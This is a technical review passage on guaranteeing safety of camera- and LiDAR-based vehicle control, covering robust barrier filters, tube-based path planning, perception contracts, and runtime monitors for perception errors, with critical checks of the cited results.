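Suppose the example vehicle can set its northward speed u directly and must stay south of a wall at 10 m. With b = 10 − x and c = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(10 − x̂ − ε). If ε = 0.5 m, the vehicle slows to a stop as its estimated position approaches 9.5 m, so its true position never exceeds 10 m.

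In this example the input has the same effect everywhere, so L_ψ = 0. When the effect varies with the state, the margin grows with the size of the input, ‖u‖, because an error in the state also means an error in what the input will do. The ‖u‖ term replaces a linear constraint in the filter's quadratic program with a second-order cone constraint, which requires a linear expression in u to be at least as large as the length of the vector εL_ψu. This constraint is still convex, so standard solvers can find the nearest permitted input while the vehicle is moving.

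A permitted input exists at every state in the safe set if

ε(x) < max{ ‖ψ(x)‖/(2L_ψ), (φ(x) + c·b(x))/(2(L_φ + c·L_b)) }.

The first term is large where the input has a strong effect on b, and the second is large where the natural motion is already safe. This limit also helps in deciding where to collect data. Suppose the error at a state is at most 0.2 m + (1 m)/√n with n training samples nearby. Meeting a tolerance of 0.7 m then takes more than 4 nearby samples, but meeting a tolerance of 0.3 m takes more than 100.

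Three restrictions matter in practice. If the system's uncontrolled motion is unsafe, the proof may need an arbitrarily large input, which no motor can supply. A single reading has to determine the whole state, but a still image doesn't reveal velocity. The safety theorem also requires a controller that depends smoothly enough on its readings, and the proof of this covers only a version with a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the safety condition at a penalty.

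The filter was tested on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. With a constant offset of 0.2 in the measured pitch (about 11°, if the unit is radians), the Segway left the safe set under the ordinary filter but not under the robust one. The result was the same when a map trained on 800 labelled images estimated position and pitch. In that second test, the largest error under the robust filter was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the proof did not strictly cover the run. The published comparison shows one trajectory per filter in each test.

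### Planning the path and its error margin together

*VISION-SLS* extends system level synthesis to nonlinear vehicles with cameras. It uses a tube around one planned path instead of a fixed region, and the size of the tube depends on how well the camera works along that path.

A pretrained vision network called DINOv2 converts each image into a long list of features. A smaller network reduces this list to a few numbers, three for a simulated car and five for a quadrotor. Training makes these numbers match a linear function of the state. It also favours functions that let the controller infer the state from several successive observations. The approach avoids methods that compress images for later reconstruction, because these often preserve details that don't matter for control.

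They then fit the state-dependent error bound, a polynomial envelope that some errors may exceed. For the car, they checked the envelope at 500 random states:

| Calibration points | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors within the envelope | 91.4% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 99% | 99% |

Tripling the data from 500 to 1,500 points brought no improvement, probably because the fit tolerates outliers however many points it has.

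The planner chooses the path, the feedback gains and the tube widths in one optimisation. The width at each step is a sum over all earlier disturbances and perception errors, each multiplied by the closed-loop response to it. The whole tube must satisfy the constraints, such as avoiding obstacles. Each error bound must hold throughout the tube, and the tube must contain every deviation that errors within those bounds can cause. An induction like the one above then shows that the vehicle stays in the tube, but only up to the last planned step, whereas Dean and Recht's condition has no time limit.

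The envelope depends on position, so the tube is narrower along a path through a clearly visible area, and the planner may take a detour through such an area. In one test, a robot had to move in the plane from (0, 2) to (0, 0) with a sensor whose error was 0.02(p_x − 2)², where p_x is the horizontal coordinate. The planned path curved towards p_x = 2, where the error is zero.

The method was compared with two others. The certainty-equivalent planner chooses its path as though perception were perfect, and the non-robust planner favors paths with good visibility but leaves no safety margin. Each method was run 50 times from each of 15 starting states. The table shows the share of runs that violated a constraint.

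| Task | *VISION-SLS* | Certainty-equivalent | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a plane | 0% | 9.87% | 12.27% |
| Car with overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.53% | 55.87% |
| Quadrotor with onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid without camera | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The car had to cross a parking area with a nearly opaque patch over the middle of the camera's view. The planner took 3.6 seconds to find a path around the patch, while the certainty-equivalent path went through it. A barrier-function method that used a neural network to predict the distance to obstacles violated constraints in 27.93% of runs.

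On the quadrotor and the humanoid, safety margins made a large difference but the choice of path did not. The certainty-equivalent planner had no violations on either system, although its tubes for the quadrotor were wider. The humanoid's perception error was the same everywhere, so no detour could reduce it. Planning the humanoid's 0.6-second backflip took 3.2 hours.

The researchers also repeated the LiDAR race-car task that Yang and colleagues used for their conformal bounds. They report that all runs were safe, compared with 93% for the earlier method.

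In a hardware test, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot drove around office furniture to a target 3 m ahead and 1.5 m to the side. The researchers trained its perception map on 1,096 images taken in varying light and used a constant error bound. The robot stayed in its tube in all three runs. This shows that the method works on a real robot, but three successes rule out only violation rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

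### Why the simulated car still broke constraints

The car had 12 violations in 750 runs, but it would have had none if all the assumptions of the safety proposition had held. The researchers don't give a cause, though their description of the experiment suggests three possible ones.

Errors above the envelope could easily account for the violations. With 99% coverage and independent errors, about 26% of the 30-step runs would contain at least one such error. Only 1.6% of runs violated a constraint, so most of these errors would have to be harmless, which is plausible because a single bad estimate rarely uses up the whole margin. Coverage on the car's actual path may also differ from coverage at random states.

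The tubes could also be too narrow even when every perception error is within the envelope. The planner approximates the car's motion with a linear model around the planned path. The proposition includes a term for the resulting error, but the researchers left it out of their implementation because the car had stayed inside the tubes in tests without it. At the car's top speed of 2 m/s, a heading deviation of 0.1 radians makes the linear model's position wrong by 1.5 mm per step. At 0.3 radians the error is 13 mm, more than the 10 mm that the planner allows for disturbances at each step.

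The third possibility is that the planner stopped too early. It stops when the path barely changes between rounds or after 20 rounds, and the published plan for the car took all 20. An unfinished plan may not satisfy its constraints exactly. However, the humanoid's plan also took 20 rounds, and its runs had no violations.

The success rate of 98.53% corresponds to 739 of the 750 runs. Adding the 12 violations gives 751, so at least one run counts as both a success and a violation. Since success means reaching the goal without a collision, that run must have broken some other constraint, such as a limit on speed or position.

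A log of the perception errors in those 12 runs would help identify the cause. If an error exceeded the envelope shortly before a violation, the envelope was probably too low, and a developer could raise it or calibrate it on whole runs. If all the errors stayed within the envelope, the cause must be the linear approximation or the unfinished optimisation, and better perception data would not help.

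## Starting from the error the controller can tolerate

An engineer with a working controller can first compute how large the perception error can be at each state without endangering the vehicle, then test whether the network stays within those limits. Most of the methods above instead bound the error first and then look for a controller and a route that can tolerate it. Starting from the controller lets the limits vary from state to state, so the network has to be accurate only where a mistake would be dangerous.

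### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract M assigns to every state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs. Let I be an invariant set, which the vehicle never leaves under perfect perception, and let F(x, y) be the next state when the controller acts on the output y. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra define a contract by two conditions:

- Conformance: the network's real output lies in M(x) at every state x in I and under all conditions in the operating region.
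- Correctness: F(x, y) lies in I for every x in I and every y in M(x).

If the contract is correct and the network conforms to it, a vehicle that starts in I stays there, by the same induction over time steps that works for linear systems. Software can check correctness because it involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion, for which engineers have equations. Conformance also involves the camera and the scene. Permitting more outputs makes conformance easier but correctness harder. Every network conforms to a contract that permits all outputs, though such a contract is rarely correct, while one that permits only the exact answer is correct but has no real network that conforms to it.

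In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) require conformance on any set that contains all the states the real system can reach. They admit that this looks circular, because the developer seems to need to know the reachable states before starting. They reply that a very rough outer bound is enough at first, and that the contract can then prove a much tighter one.

### A lane-keeping example

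A vehicle 1.6 m wide drives along a lane 4 m wide, so its centre must stay within 1.2 m of the centre line. Let x be its offset in metres, positive to the left. At each step the controller removes half of the offset x̂ that it perceives, and the wind pushes the vehicle sideways by v, which is at most 0.1 m in either direction:

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5x̂(k) + v(k).

The next offset stays within 1.2 m in any permitted wind exactly when |x − 0.5x̂| ≤ 1.1. The largest correct contract is therefore

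M(x) = [2x − 2.2, 2x + 2.2].

| True offset | Permitted estimates | Permitted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2.2 to 2.2 m | −2.2 to 2.2 m |
| 0.6 m | −1.0 to 3.4 m | −1.6 to 2.8 m |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 to 4.6 m | −1.0 to 3.4 m |

A uniform error bound would have to be 1 m, the strictest limit in the table. A network with errors of up to 1.5 m within 0.7 m of the centre line and up to 1 m elsewhere would fail that bound but satisfy the contract. The contract's limits also depend on the direction of the error. At the left edge, the network may place the vehicle up to 3.4 m too far left but only 1 m too far right.

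The error the contract permits depends on the engineer's requirement. Suppose there is no wind and the offset x must never grow. For a vehicle to the left of the centre, the estimate must then lie between 0 and 4x. At an offset of 10 cm, it can be anywhere from 0 to 40 cm, but on the centre line it must be exactly 0. No real network can meet this requirement on the centre line, even though that is the safest place on the road. If offsets below 0.5 m are allowed to grow to 0.5 m, the permitted error on the centre line becomes 1 m in either direction.

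### Building contracts from recorded images

In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built contracts of this kind for a simulated electric car in a 4 m lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further software converts them into an offset and a heading error. The researchers covered offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15°, and divided this range into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell they took these steps:

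1. Fit a linear function to pairs of true and perceived values. Its output is the centre of the permitted set, which allows for any systematic bias in the network.
2. Search all states in the cell for the unsafe output nearest to that centre. An output is unsafe if the car's tracking error, a combination of offset and heading error, would grow after the controller acted on it.
3. Set the radius of the permitted set just below that distance.

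The data thus determine the centre, and the safety requirement determines the radius. The calculation took at most 23 minutes for 160 cells. The researchers then inserted the contract into the controller's C code and verified the combination with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs against stated conditions.

To measure conformance, the researchers collected at least 300 test images per cell, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They report the share of conforming outputs for each cell but no overall figure. With the finest division, the share exceeded 90% in several cells. It was close to zero around the lane centre, for the same reason as in the example, and low where the car was far from the centre and pointing away from it. When the researchers required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, the share was no longer low around the centre, but it remained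 low where the car was far away and pointing outward. A simulated robot that drives between rows of crops showed nearly the same pattern under the original, stricter requirement.

With 300 images, Hsieh and colleagues can say with 90% confidence that the true share in a cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. That confidence applies to each cell separately, and the margin has to grow to 11 points for it to hold for all 160 cells together. Even if all 300 images conform, an exact calculation at 90% confidence still allows a miss rate of up to 0.76%, or one miss every 13 seconds at ten images a second.

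Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) later reran the method with a relaxed requirement and published averages in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. In cells where every training output was safe, the permitted sets contained 94.68% of these outputs on average and 64.16% in the worst cell. In the other cells, they contained 50.94% of the safe outputs on average and none in the worst cell.

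One reason is that a ball fits the set of safe outputs poorly, as the lopsided limits in the example suggest. Astorga and colleagues replace it with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the true and perceived values. A learning program proposes a tree that accepts all the safe training outputs. A solver then looks for an output that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner has to exclude it in the next round. The search succeeded in 33 or 38 of the 40 cells, depending on the form of the tests, and in each of those cells the resulting contract contained at least 99.6% of the safe training outputs. The search took more than 90 seconds per cell instead of 5.

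The correctness guarantee for these contracts also has a small gap. Rounding and the solver's approximations of trigonometric functions sometimes cause it to return only false counterexamples. The researchers accept the contract in those cases, but acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof.

The network itself is a larger problem. Even under the relaxed requirement, 10 of the 40 cells in the main experiment contained at least one image whose output would break the invariant. No contract can satisfy both conditions in such a cell, because conformance requires the set to include that output and correctness requires excluding it. In one image, LaneNet mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road, so the car's estimated position would have been in the left lane when the car was in the rightmost one.

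### Giving up conditions instead of accuracy

If no contract works in every kind of light, the developer can shrink the operating region. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) automate this in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* for a simulated aircraft that finds the runway by camera from 2.3 km away. Their algorithm fits a contract to images from a wide range of light intensities and sun angles, then checks whether the aircraft would always converge to its approach path. If not, it narrows the range toward one nominal condition and repeats. The final range has an irregular shape because some combinations of light intensity and sun angle are harmful even though each value is acceptable by itself. An earlier version of the algorithm, in *Refining Perception Contracts*, showed that a low sun could make the landing unsafe.

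Both versions set a target share of conforming outputs and calculate how many samples this takes. By this formula, estimating the share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 samples. But the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples, so the measured share will tend to be too high. The 2025 paper also states that its algorithm always returns a valid contract, but its definition requires a valid contract to cover every output, and the fitting step targets only the chosen share.

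### Sets that contain the true state

A moving vehicle cannot look up M(x), because it doesn't know x. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, therefore train a second network that takes the perceived value and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true one with high probability. Training penalises ellipsoids for missing the true value and for their volume, since an ellipsoid that filled the whole room would never miss but would be useless.

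They tested this on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad whose position it did not know. The perception module was a standard marker detector, not a neural network. Most of its error arose because the camera image lagged behind the motion-capture system that measured the quadcopter's position. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high around the pad's position. If the ellipsoid fitted into a box of that size, the quadcopter flew above its centre and landed. Otherwise it flew to the near surface of the ellipsoid and measured again.

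The quadcopter landed correctly in all ten runs with the ellipsoids, but failed in nine of ten when it treated every measurement as reliable. Ten successes rule out only failure rates above 26%, at 95% confidence, but the comparison leaves little doubt that the ellipsoids helped.

The ellipsoids missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements. Sun and colleagues describe a test of about 300 measurements, but one miss in 300 would be 0.33%, so the test probably included more. The 0.19% is also an average over all measurements, whereas the quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid is small, and small ellipsoids may miss more often. When the researchers increased the camera's lag by enlarging its image buffer, without changing the room, pad or marker, the miss rate rose step by step from 0.19% to 11.05%.

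Their theorem on the miss rate adds little to these measurements. Its bound contains the term (12L/a)·√(q/N), where q is the number of network parameters, N is the number of training samples, L is a Lipschitz constant, and a is a training setting. The network has roughly 11,000 parameters and the data set has 5,000 samples, so the term is about 18L/a. Unless L/a is below about 0.06, the bound is at least 100%, which any miss rate satisfies.

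### Correcting the estimate while driving

Miao and colleagues use a similar inverse to correct a car's perception as it drives. The preimage of an output y is the set of all states at which the contract permits it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}.

If the network conforms, the true state is always in this set. The controller then acts as though the car were in the riskiest state of the set. For example, if the camera puts the car ahead at 20 m and the preimage ranges from 14 to 26 m, the controller brakes for a gap of 14 m, which is also safe at any larger gap.

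The safety theorem requires states to be ordered by risk so that an input that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. This holds for following distance but not for lane keeping. In the lane example, if the network's error can be as large as 1 m and its estimate is 0, the preimage ranges from −1 to 1 m, and both ends are equally close to an edge of the lane. If the controller assumes +1 m and the true offset is −1 m, it steers the wrong way and the vehicle ends up at −1.5 m, outside the invariant set, even without wind. Without the correction, the vehicle would have stayed at −1 m. No measure of risk can avoid this problem in a lane with two edges, because some inputs that are safe near one edge are unsafe near the other. The paper nevertheless uses distance from the lane centre as its example of a valid measure.

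The researchers trained a Bayesian neural network on 5,000 pairs of true and perceived values from three hours of simulated driving, rather than computing the preimage from a contract. The network returns many possible states instead of one. They then tested adaptive cruise control with lane keeping on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three steering controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, every scenario was safe. With the real perception networks, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. In these 33, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the correction did not work simply by stopping the car.

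The researchers examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and attributed them to non-conformance, meaning that at some point the predicted set missed the true state. This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't distinguish the failures from the successes, because the 33 successful runs probably contained misses too. On data from scenarios outside the training set, only 91.2% of the predicted sets contained the true state. If misses were independent, a run of 50 images would have a 1% chance of containing none.

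The results also differ sharply by controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios recovered |
|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 of 15 |

All three controllers drove on the same roads in the same weather with the same perception networks. Either some controllers tolerate a wrong set better than others, or some steer the car into places where the sets are wrong more often. The lane-keeping problem may also have contributed, and the published results don't separate these causes.

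### Detection probabilities for emergency braking

A contract that forbids even one bad output is too strict for some systems. An emergency braking system can miss an obstacle in several images and still stop the car in time if it detects the obstacle in the next few. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the set of permitted outputs with a range for the probability of detection at each distance. A verification program combines these ranges with a model of the car and its brakes, and computes the lowest and highest possible probability of avoiding a collision.

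They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, estimate the detection probability in each bin, and widen that estimate twice. First they compute a confidence interval from the images in the bin, wide enough for all the intervals to hold simultaneously. Then they add the amount by which the probability changes within the bin, according to a curve fitted to all the data.

In the synthetic study, the true detection probability is 50% at 35 m and 62% at 30 m. With 1,000 images in this bin and ten bins in total, the confidence interval extends about 4 points on either side of the measured share, and the second step adds 12 more. Halving the bin width spreads the same data over twenty bins, which widens the confidence interval to about 7 points on either side but cuts the addition to 6. The total falls from about 17 points to 13. Continuing to narrow the bins would eventually leave too few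 images in each, and the total would rise again.

For a more realistic test, Cleaveland and colleagues used the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator, with a parked car as the obstacle. The braking system approached the car 500 times from 50 m at 20 m/s and crashed 330 times, which puts the true collision rate between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The range computed by their method contained this interval at every bin width. Without the second widening, it did so only for narrow bins, and without either widening it never did.

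The proof assumes that the fitted curve never understates how much the detection probability changes within a bin. The researchers say this assumption largely held in their studies and leave a theoretical treatment to future work. The confidence intervals also require independent images, but the 181,000 images came from only 500 approaches. Like Scarbro and colleagues' calculation for the taxiing aircraft, the model does not account for errors that persist over several images.

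### Whether conformance can be more than a test result

A contract can save a lot of data where safety doesn't depend on accuracy. In the example square, a uniform bound of 0.5 m takes 2,500 cells, under the earlier assumptions about label errors and Lipschitz constants. Suppose the controller needs 0.5 m only within 2 m of the boundary and can tolerate 1.5 m elsewhere. The outer strip then takes 900 cells and the interior about 130, which reduces the total by almost 60%. If an engineer changes the controller, the permitted sets have to be recomputed, but the recorded pairs of true and perceived values stay valid wherever they cover the region.

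However, while software may prove that every output permitted by a published contract is safe, the claim that the network produces only permitted outputs rests on a few hundred or a few thousand images. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share of outputs that conform as a probability of safety, because their test images follow a uniform distribution and the conditions a car encounters on the road do not. Nearly all the work on contracts comes from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, and apart from the quadcopter landings, the group used only simulated vehicles.

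Astorga and colleagues argue that nobody can prove conformance to the contract because there is no formal description of which images belong to which state. They recommend extensive testing instead, including on synthetic images of rare events, and checks against the contract in places where extra sensors reveal the true state. Miao and colleagues add that any method that learns the sets from data has the same problem.

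This is convincing for ordinary streets, but a developer can do more under explicit assumptions. In the lane example, the contract permits errors of 1 m at every offset, so conformance follows if dense sampling and a Lipschitz constant limit the error to 0.9 m everywhere. A developer who doesn't trust the Lipschitz constant can count whole runs instead of images. If 59 independent runs with the final controller contain no output outside the contract, then with 95% confidence at least 95% of similar runs will contain none either, and correctness makes every run that stays within the contract safe. None of the studies of contracts reports conformance in this form.

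## Checking after deployment that the bound still applies

A proof or calibration establishes an error bound before deployment, but the vehicle, its camera and its surroundings keep changing afterwards. The vehicle can't measure its perception error in operation, because that would require knowing the true position, so it can only check for signs that one of the bound's conditions no longer holds.

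### Four ways a bound lapses

| What has changed | What the vehicle can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle has left the region | Its estimated position, its wheel rotations | Its true position |
| The scene has changed | Brightness, blur, date, weather reports | Whether the change affects the estimate |
| The controller has changed | The software version, the planned route | The errors in places that the old controller rarely visited |
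| The sensor has drifted | Late or missing images, disagreement with other sensors | A slow shift that looks like a change of position |

A new controller is the easiest change to notice, because somebody has to install it. Worn tyres or a heavier load can alter the vehicle's path in the same way without any software change.

A scene can change a lot while every position stays the same. *One year in a forest* (2026) tested localisation against maps recorded in June, October and January. Even the best method exceeded a 2% error margin in two winter cases. An operator could anticipate this seasonal change from the date, but not a newly parked van.

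Sensor drift can be hard to see in the images. If a knock turns the example vehicle's camera by 1°, the image stays as sharp and bright as before, but a landmark 20 m away appears where it would if the vehicle stood 35 cm to one side.

### Checking the region with an estimate in doubt

An alarm that triggers when the estimate lies outside the square can miss the vehicle leaving it, because the estimate is reliable only while the vehicle is inside. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the faulty map kept returning 0 as the vehicle moved past 10 m, so this alarm would never have triggered.

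Checking the estimate against a smaller square solves part of the problem. Suppose the vehicle starts at a surveyed charging dock, so its first position is known. While it is in the region, it is at most ε farther out than its estimate, and its speed limits how far it can move before the next image. With ε = 0.5 m, a speed of 2 m/s and ten images a second, an estimate within 9.3 m on each axis guarantees that the vehicle is still within 10 m at the next image. If it needs another metre to stop, the alarm must sound when the estimate reaches 8.3 m. The check works even if the vehicle strays from its route, but not if the scene changes, because the bound can then fail anywhere in the square.

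A second sensor can reveal such failures. Suppose the camera's error bound is 0.5 m and a satellite receiver's is 1 m. If their readings differ by more than 1.5 m, at least one bound has failed, though the comparison doesn't show which. If they agree to within 1.5 m, the camera's error may still be as large as 2.5 m, even when the receiver's bound holds. For agreement alone to guarantee a small error, the second sensor would have to be so accurate that the vehicle would hardly need the camera.

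Comparing each estimate with the position predicted from the previous estimate and the control input exposes sudden errors. In the one-dimensional example, the estimate at step 0 is 0 and the input is 5, so the vehicle should be at 5, but the map returns 0. With ε = 0.5 m, a correct estimate could differ from the prediction by at most 1.1 m, so the alarm sounds. It sounds again at step 2. From step 3 onwards, the input is 0 and the estimate stays at 0, so the prediction and estimate agree while the vehicle runs away. An alarm must therefore stay on until someone confirms the position independently. The check also misses gradual errors, such as one that grows by 10 cm per image, which passes every time but reaches 1 m after a second.

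Correction by contract preimages, described earlier, doesn't replace these checks, because it assumes that the network still conforms to its contract.

### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A monitor can also examine the image before anyone uses the estimate. For the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, the simplest test is whether any training image lies within the bandwidth γ. For neural networks, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares three kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in images:

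- The operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles, which it would get from separate satellite and inertial sensors.
- The image monitor rejects images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges.
- The network monitor rejects images that produce unusual values inside the network.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

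| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted images | Wrong images caught by rejecting as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Image | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% | 3.9% |
| Network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% | 8.2% |

Together, the three monitors miss 52% of the images that the perception map gets wrong and reject 39% of those it gets right. The operating-domain and image monitors perform barely better than chance. The monitors' combined gain is almost the sum of their separate gains, but three monitors that rejected images at random would show nearly the same pattern, so this is weak support for the researchers' claim that the monitors are complementary.

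The image monitor works better when the images are badly degraded. In the heaviest simulated fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images and the monitor missed only 1.2%, although it rejected 95% of all images to do so. Medium frosted-glass blur raised the network's error rate to 38.6%, but the monitor still rejected 19% of images, the same share as without blur.

The experiment covers only rejection and leaves the fallback to other aircraft systems. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor together with its fallback on a ground robot in smoke-filled tunnels. A network learns what sequences of LiDAR scans look like in clear air, using twelve features such as the number of returns and the disagreement between the LiDAR and radar positions. If its reconstruction error exceeds the 99th percentile for clear air, the robot switches to radar.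 It also switches if the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old, because the network produces no new output when scans stop arriving.

In one smoke run the LiDAR position drifted, and in the other the scans stopped. The robot switched to radar both times, and it made no lasting switch in two clear-air runs. Four runs are too few to establish a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Mukherjee and colleagues also had no independent measurement of position, so their reference in smoke was radar, the same sensor the robot had switched to. The monitor may also be slow because it averages its score over 50 scans at about five per second, so a moderate rise in the score could take up to ten seconds to trigger the switch.

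### Checking the output against known geometry

If the camera sees an object of known shape, the vehicle can test whether the network's output is physically possible. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, do this with the four corners of a runway. They compute the aircraft pose that best fits the predicted corners, project the real corners back into the image from that pose, and compare the two sets. (The printed algorithm has its final inequality the wrong way round, so it would reject the good fits. The text describes the intended test.)

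Valentin and colleagues introduced a known failure into their validation images, in which the far end of the runway is placed 184 m too close, and the resulting mismatches were clearly separate from the normal ones. However, four corners give eight coordinates and a pose has six parameters, so only two independent kinds of inconsistency are visible. If all the corners shift together in a way that matches another pose, the estimated position will be wrong even though the fit is perfect.

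The test measures each mismatch against the network's predicted uncertainty and assumes that errors are normally distributed. The researchers warn that a network can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images. *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu and Campbell, 2025) reports that localisation errors stop following a normal distribution in poor weather and lighting. The alarm threshold is therefore least reliable in these conditions, when a vehicle most needs it.

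### How missed alarms add to the risk

Let q be the probability that a condition lapses during a run, m the probability that the monitor misses the lapse or notices it too late, f the probability that the fallback fails, and a the probability of a false alarm. With a whole-run miss rate α under valid conditions,

probability of failure ≤ α + q(m + (1 − m)f) + af.

Failure here means that the vehicle relies on an estimate whose error exceeds the bound, or that its fallback fails. With α = 0.05, q = 0.02, m = 0.5, f = 0.05 and a = 0.1, the total is 6.55%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer would have to calibrate the bound with α = 0.0345. False alarms add half a percentage point to the total, because each one makes the vehicle rely on a fallback that can fail.

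*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports measured values for m and f, although it monitors failed tasks rather than perception errors. On a packing robot, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and 13 of the 15 attempted recoveries worked. Five failures therefore remained, three that the monitor missed and two where the recovery failed.

Aviation engineers count missed alarms as part of risk. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) define integrity risk as the probability that the error exceeds a limit and no alarm sounds. They multiply the probability of each type of fault by the probability that it causes an undetected error above the limit, and reserve part of the risk budget for unmonitored faults. From this they compute an error bound for each image. If the bound exceeds the limit, the aircraft switches to other instruments. Without assumptions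 about which faults can occur, the bound would be infinite. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) proposes a similar rule for vehicles in road tunnels, but treats its bound as a candidate until tests establish its coverage and time to alert.

A developer can calibrate m by applying conformal prediction to recorded failures. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) does this with 50 unsafe flights per data set, and the miss rate over 500 test trajectories stayed below the chosen limit. By the usual ranking argument, 50 failures can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%. For the example vehicle, the developer would have to stage lapses, for instance by parking vans in view, and the result would cover only lapses of the same kind. The probability q is harder to estimate because it must account for changes nobody has thought of.

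### How likely the verified model is to hold in a new place

Peper and colleagues calculate how probable it is that a model verified in one environment also describes the system in another. Their 2025 framework has three steps:

1. Divide the states into cells, record how often the network returns each possible estimate in each cell, and replace these frequencies with confidence intervals.
2. Use a verification program to find the lowest probability of a safe run that is consistent with the intervals.
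3. Collect runs with known true states in the new environment, and compute for each cell the probability that the new frequencies lie within the old intervals.

Suppose a cell of the example square has only two possible outputs, an error above 0.5 m or an error below it. In the original survey, 10 of 200 images have large errors, which gives a 95% interval of 2.4% to 9.0% for the rate of large errors. In the new environment, 8 of 100 images have large errors. With a uniform prior, in which every rate is equally likely, the probability that the new environment's true rate lies in that interval is 56%. If 5 of 100 images had large errors, the same share as in the survey, the probability would still be only about 86%, because 100 images leave the rate uncertain.

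In the main experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target in an area 12 units wide, divided into 576 cells. The verified probability of success was between 69% and 84%, depending on where the agent started. The researchers scored each environment by taking the median over all cells. Four data sets from the unchanged environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten environments in which the estimates were off by a constant 2.45 to 3 units all scored 0.00, and the agent's success rate in them ranged from 50.5% to 2.5%.

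The score thus separates an unchanged environment from a drastically changed one. The smallest offset tested would be about 4 m when scaled to the example square. The researchers excluded smaller offsets because they couldn't decide whether to count them as changed, so the experiment doesn't show how the score responds to an offset of 0.5 m.

The score also isn't the probability that the whole model is valid, because it is a median and up to half of the cells can fall below it, while the safety theorem requires every cell to conform at once. Because the framework updates each cell separately, the probability that they all conform is the product of the cell values, which would be 0.3% even with 0.99 in each of 576 cells. The framework needs the true states, so it can't run during normal driving, but it is still useful as an acceptance test before a vehicle moves to a new site or starts a new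 season.

### Widening the bound for an expected change

Robust conformal prediction enlarges a calibrated bound to allow for a limited change in the error distribution. Two recent planning methods use it to bound errors in predicting where other road users will go. Their results are therefore not evidence about perception, though the mathematics could apply there too.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* deals with a change of controller. It assumes that the vehicle observes its state perfectly and that the distribution of errors at each state stays the same, so a new controller changes only how often the vehicle visits each state. The method divides the states into regions and assumes that moving by one metre changes the probability of any event, such as an error above 0.5 m, by at most L_R. In a region of width Δ, calibrating at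 level 1 − α + L_RΔ keeps the 1 − α guarantee valid for any pattern of visits, provided that L_RΔ < α.

This condition is hard to meet for perception. With α = 0.05 and regions 5 m wide, L_R has to be below one percentage point per metre. If it is ten percentage points per metre, regions 25 cm wide would satisfy the condition and raise the level to 97.5%. The example square would then have 6,400 regions, each with at least 39 calibration cases, for a total of about 250,000. With data that dense, the developer could reasonably attempt a uniform bound instead.

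In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that a change in the surroundings can be described by a quantity the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model learns how prediction errors depend on this quantity and produces artificial calibration errors for the quantity's current value. The bound then includes a correction for the distance r between the artificial and real error distributions.

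The method was tested in a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles and ten changed environments, five of which supplied the training data. With the correction, coverage met the 90% target in all ten, and there were almost no collisions. A bound calibrated in one fixed environment led to frequent collisions when the vehicle planned its path only once. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions even when coverage was poor, so a low collision rate doesn't prove that a bound is valid.

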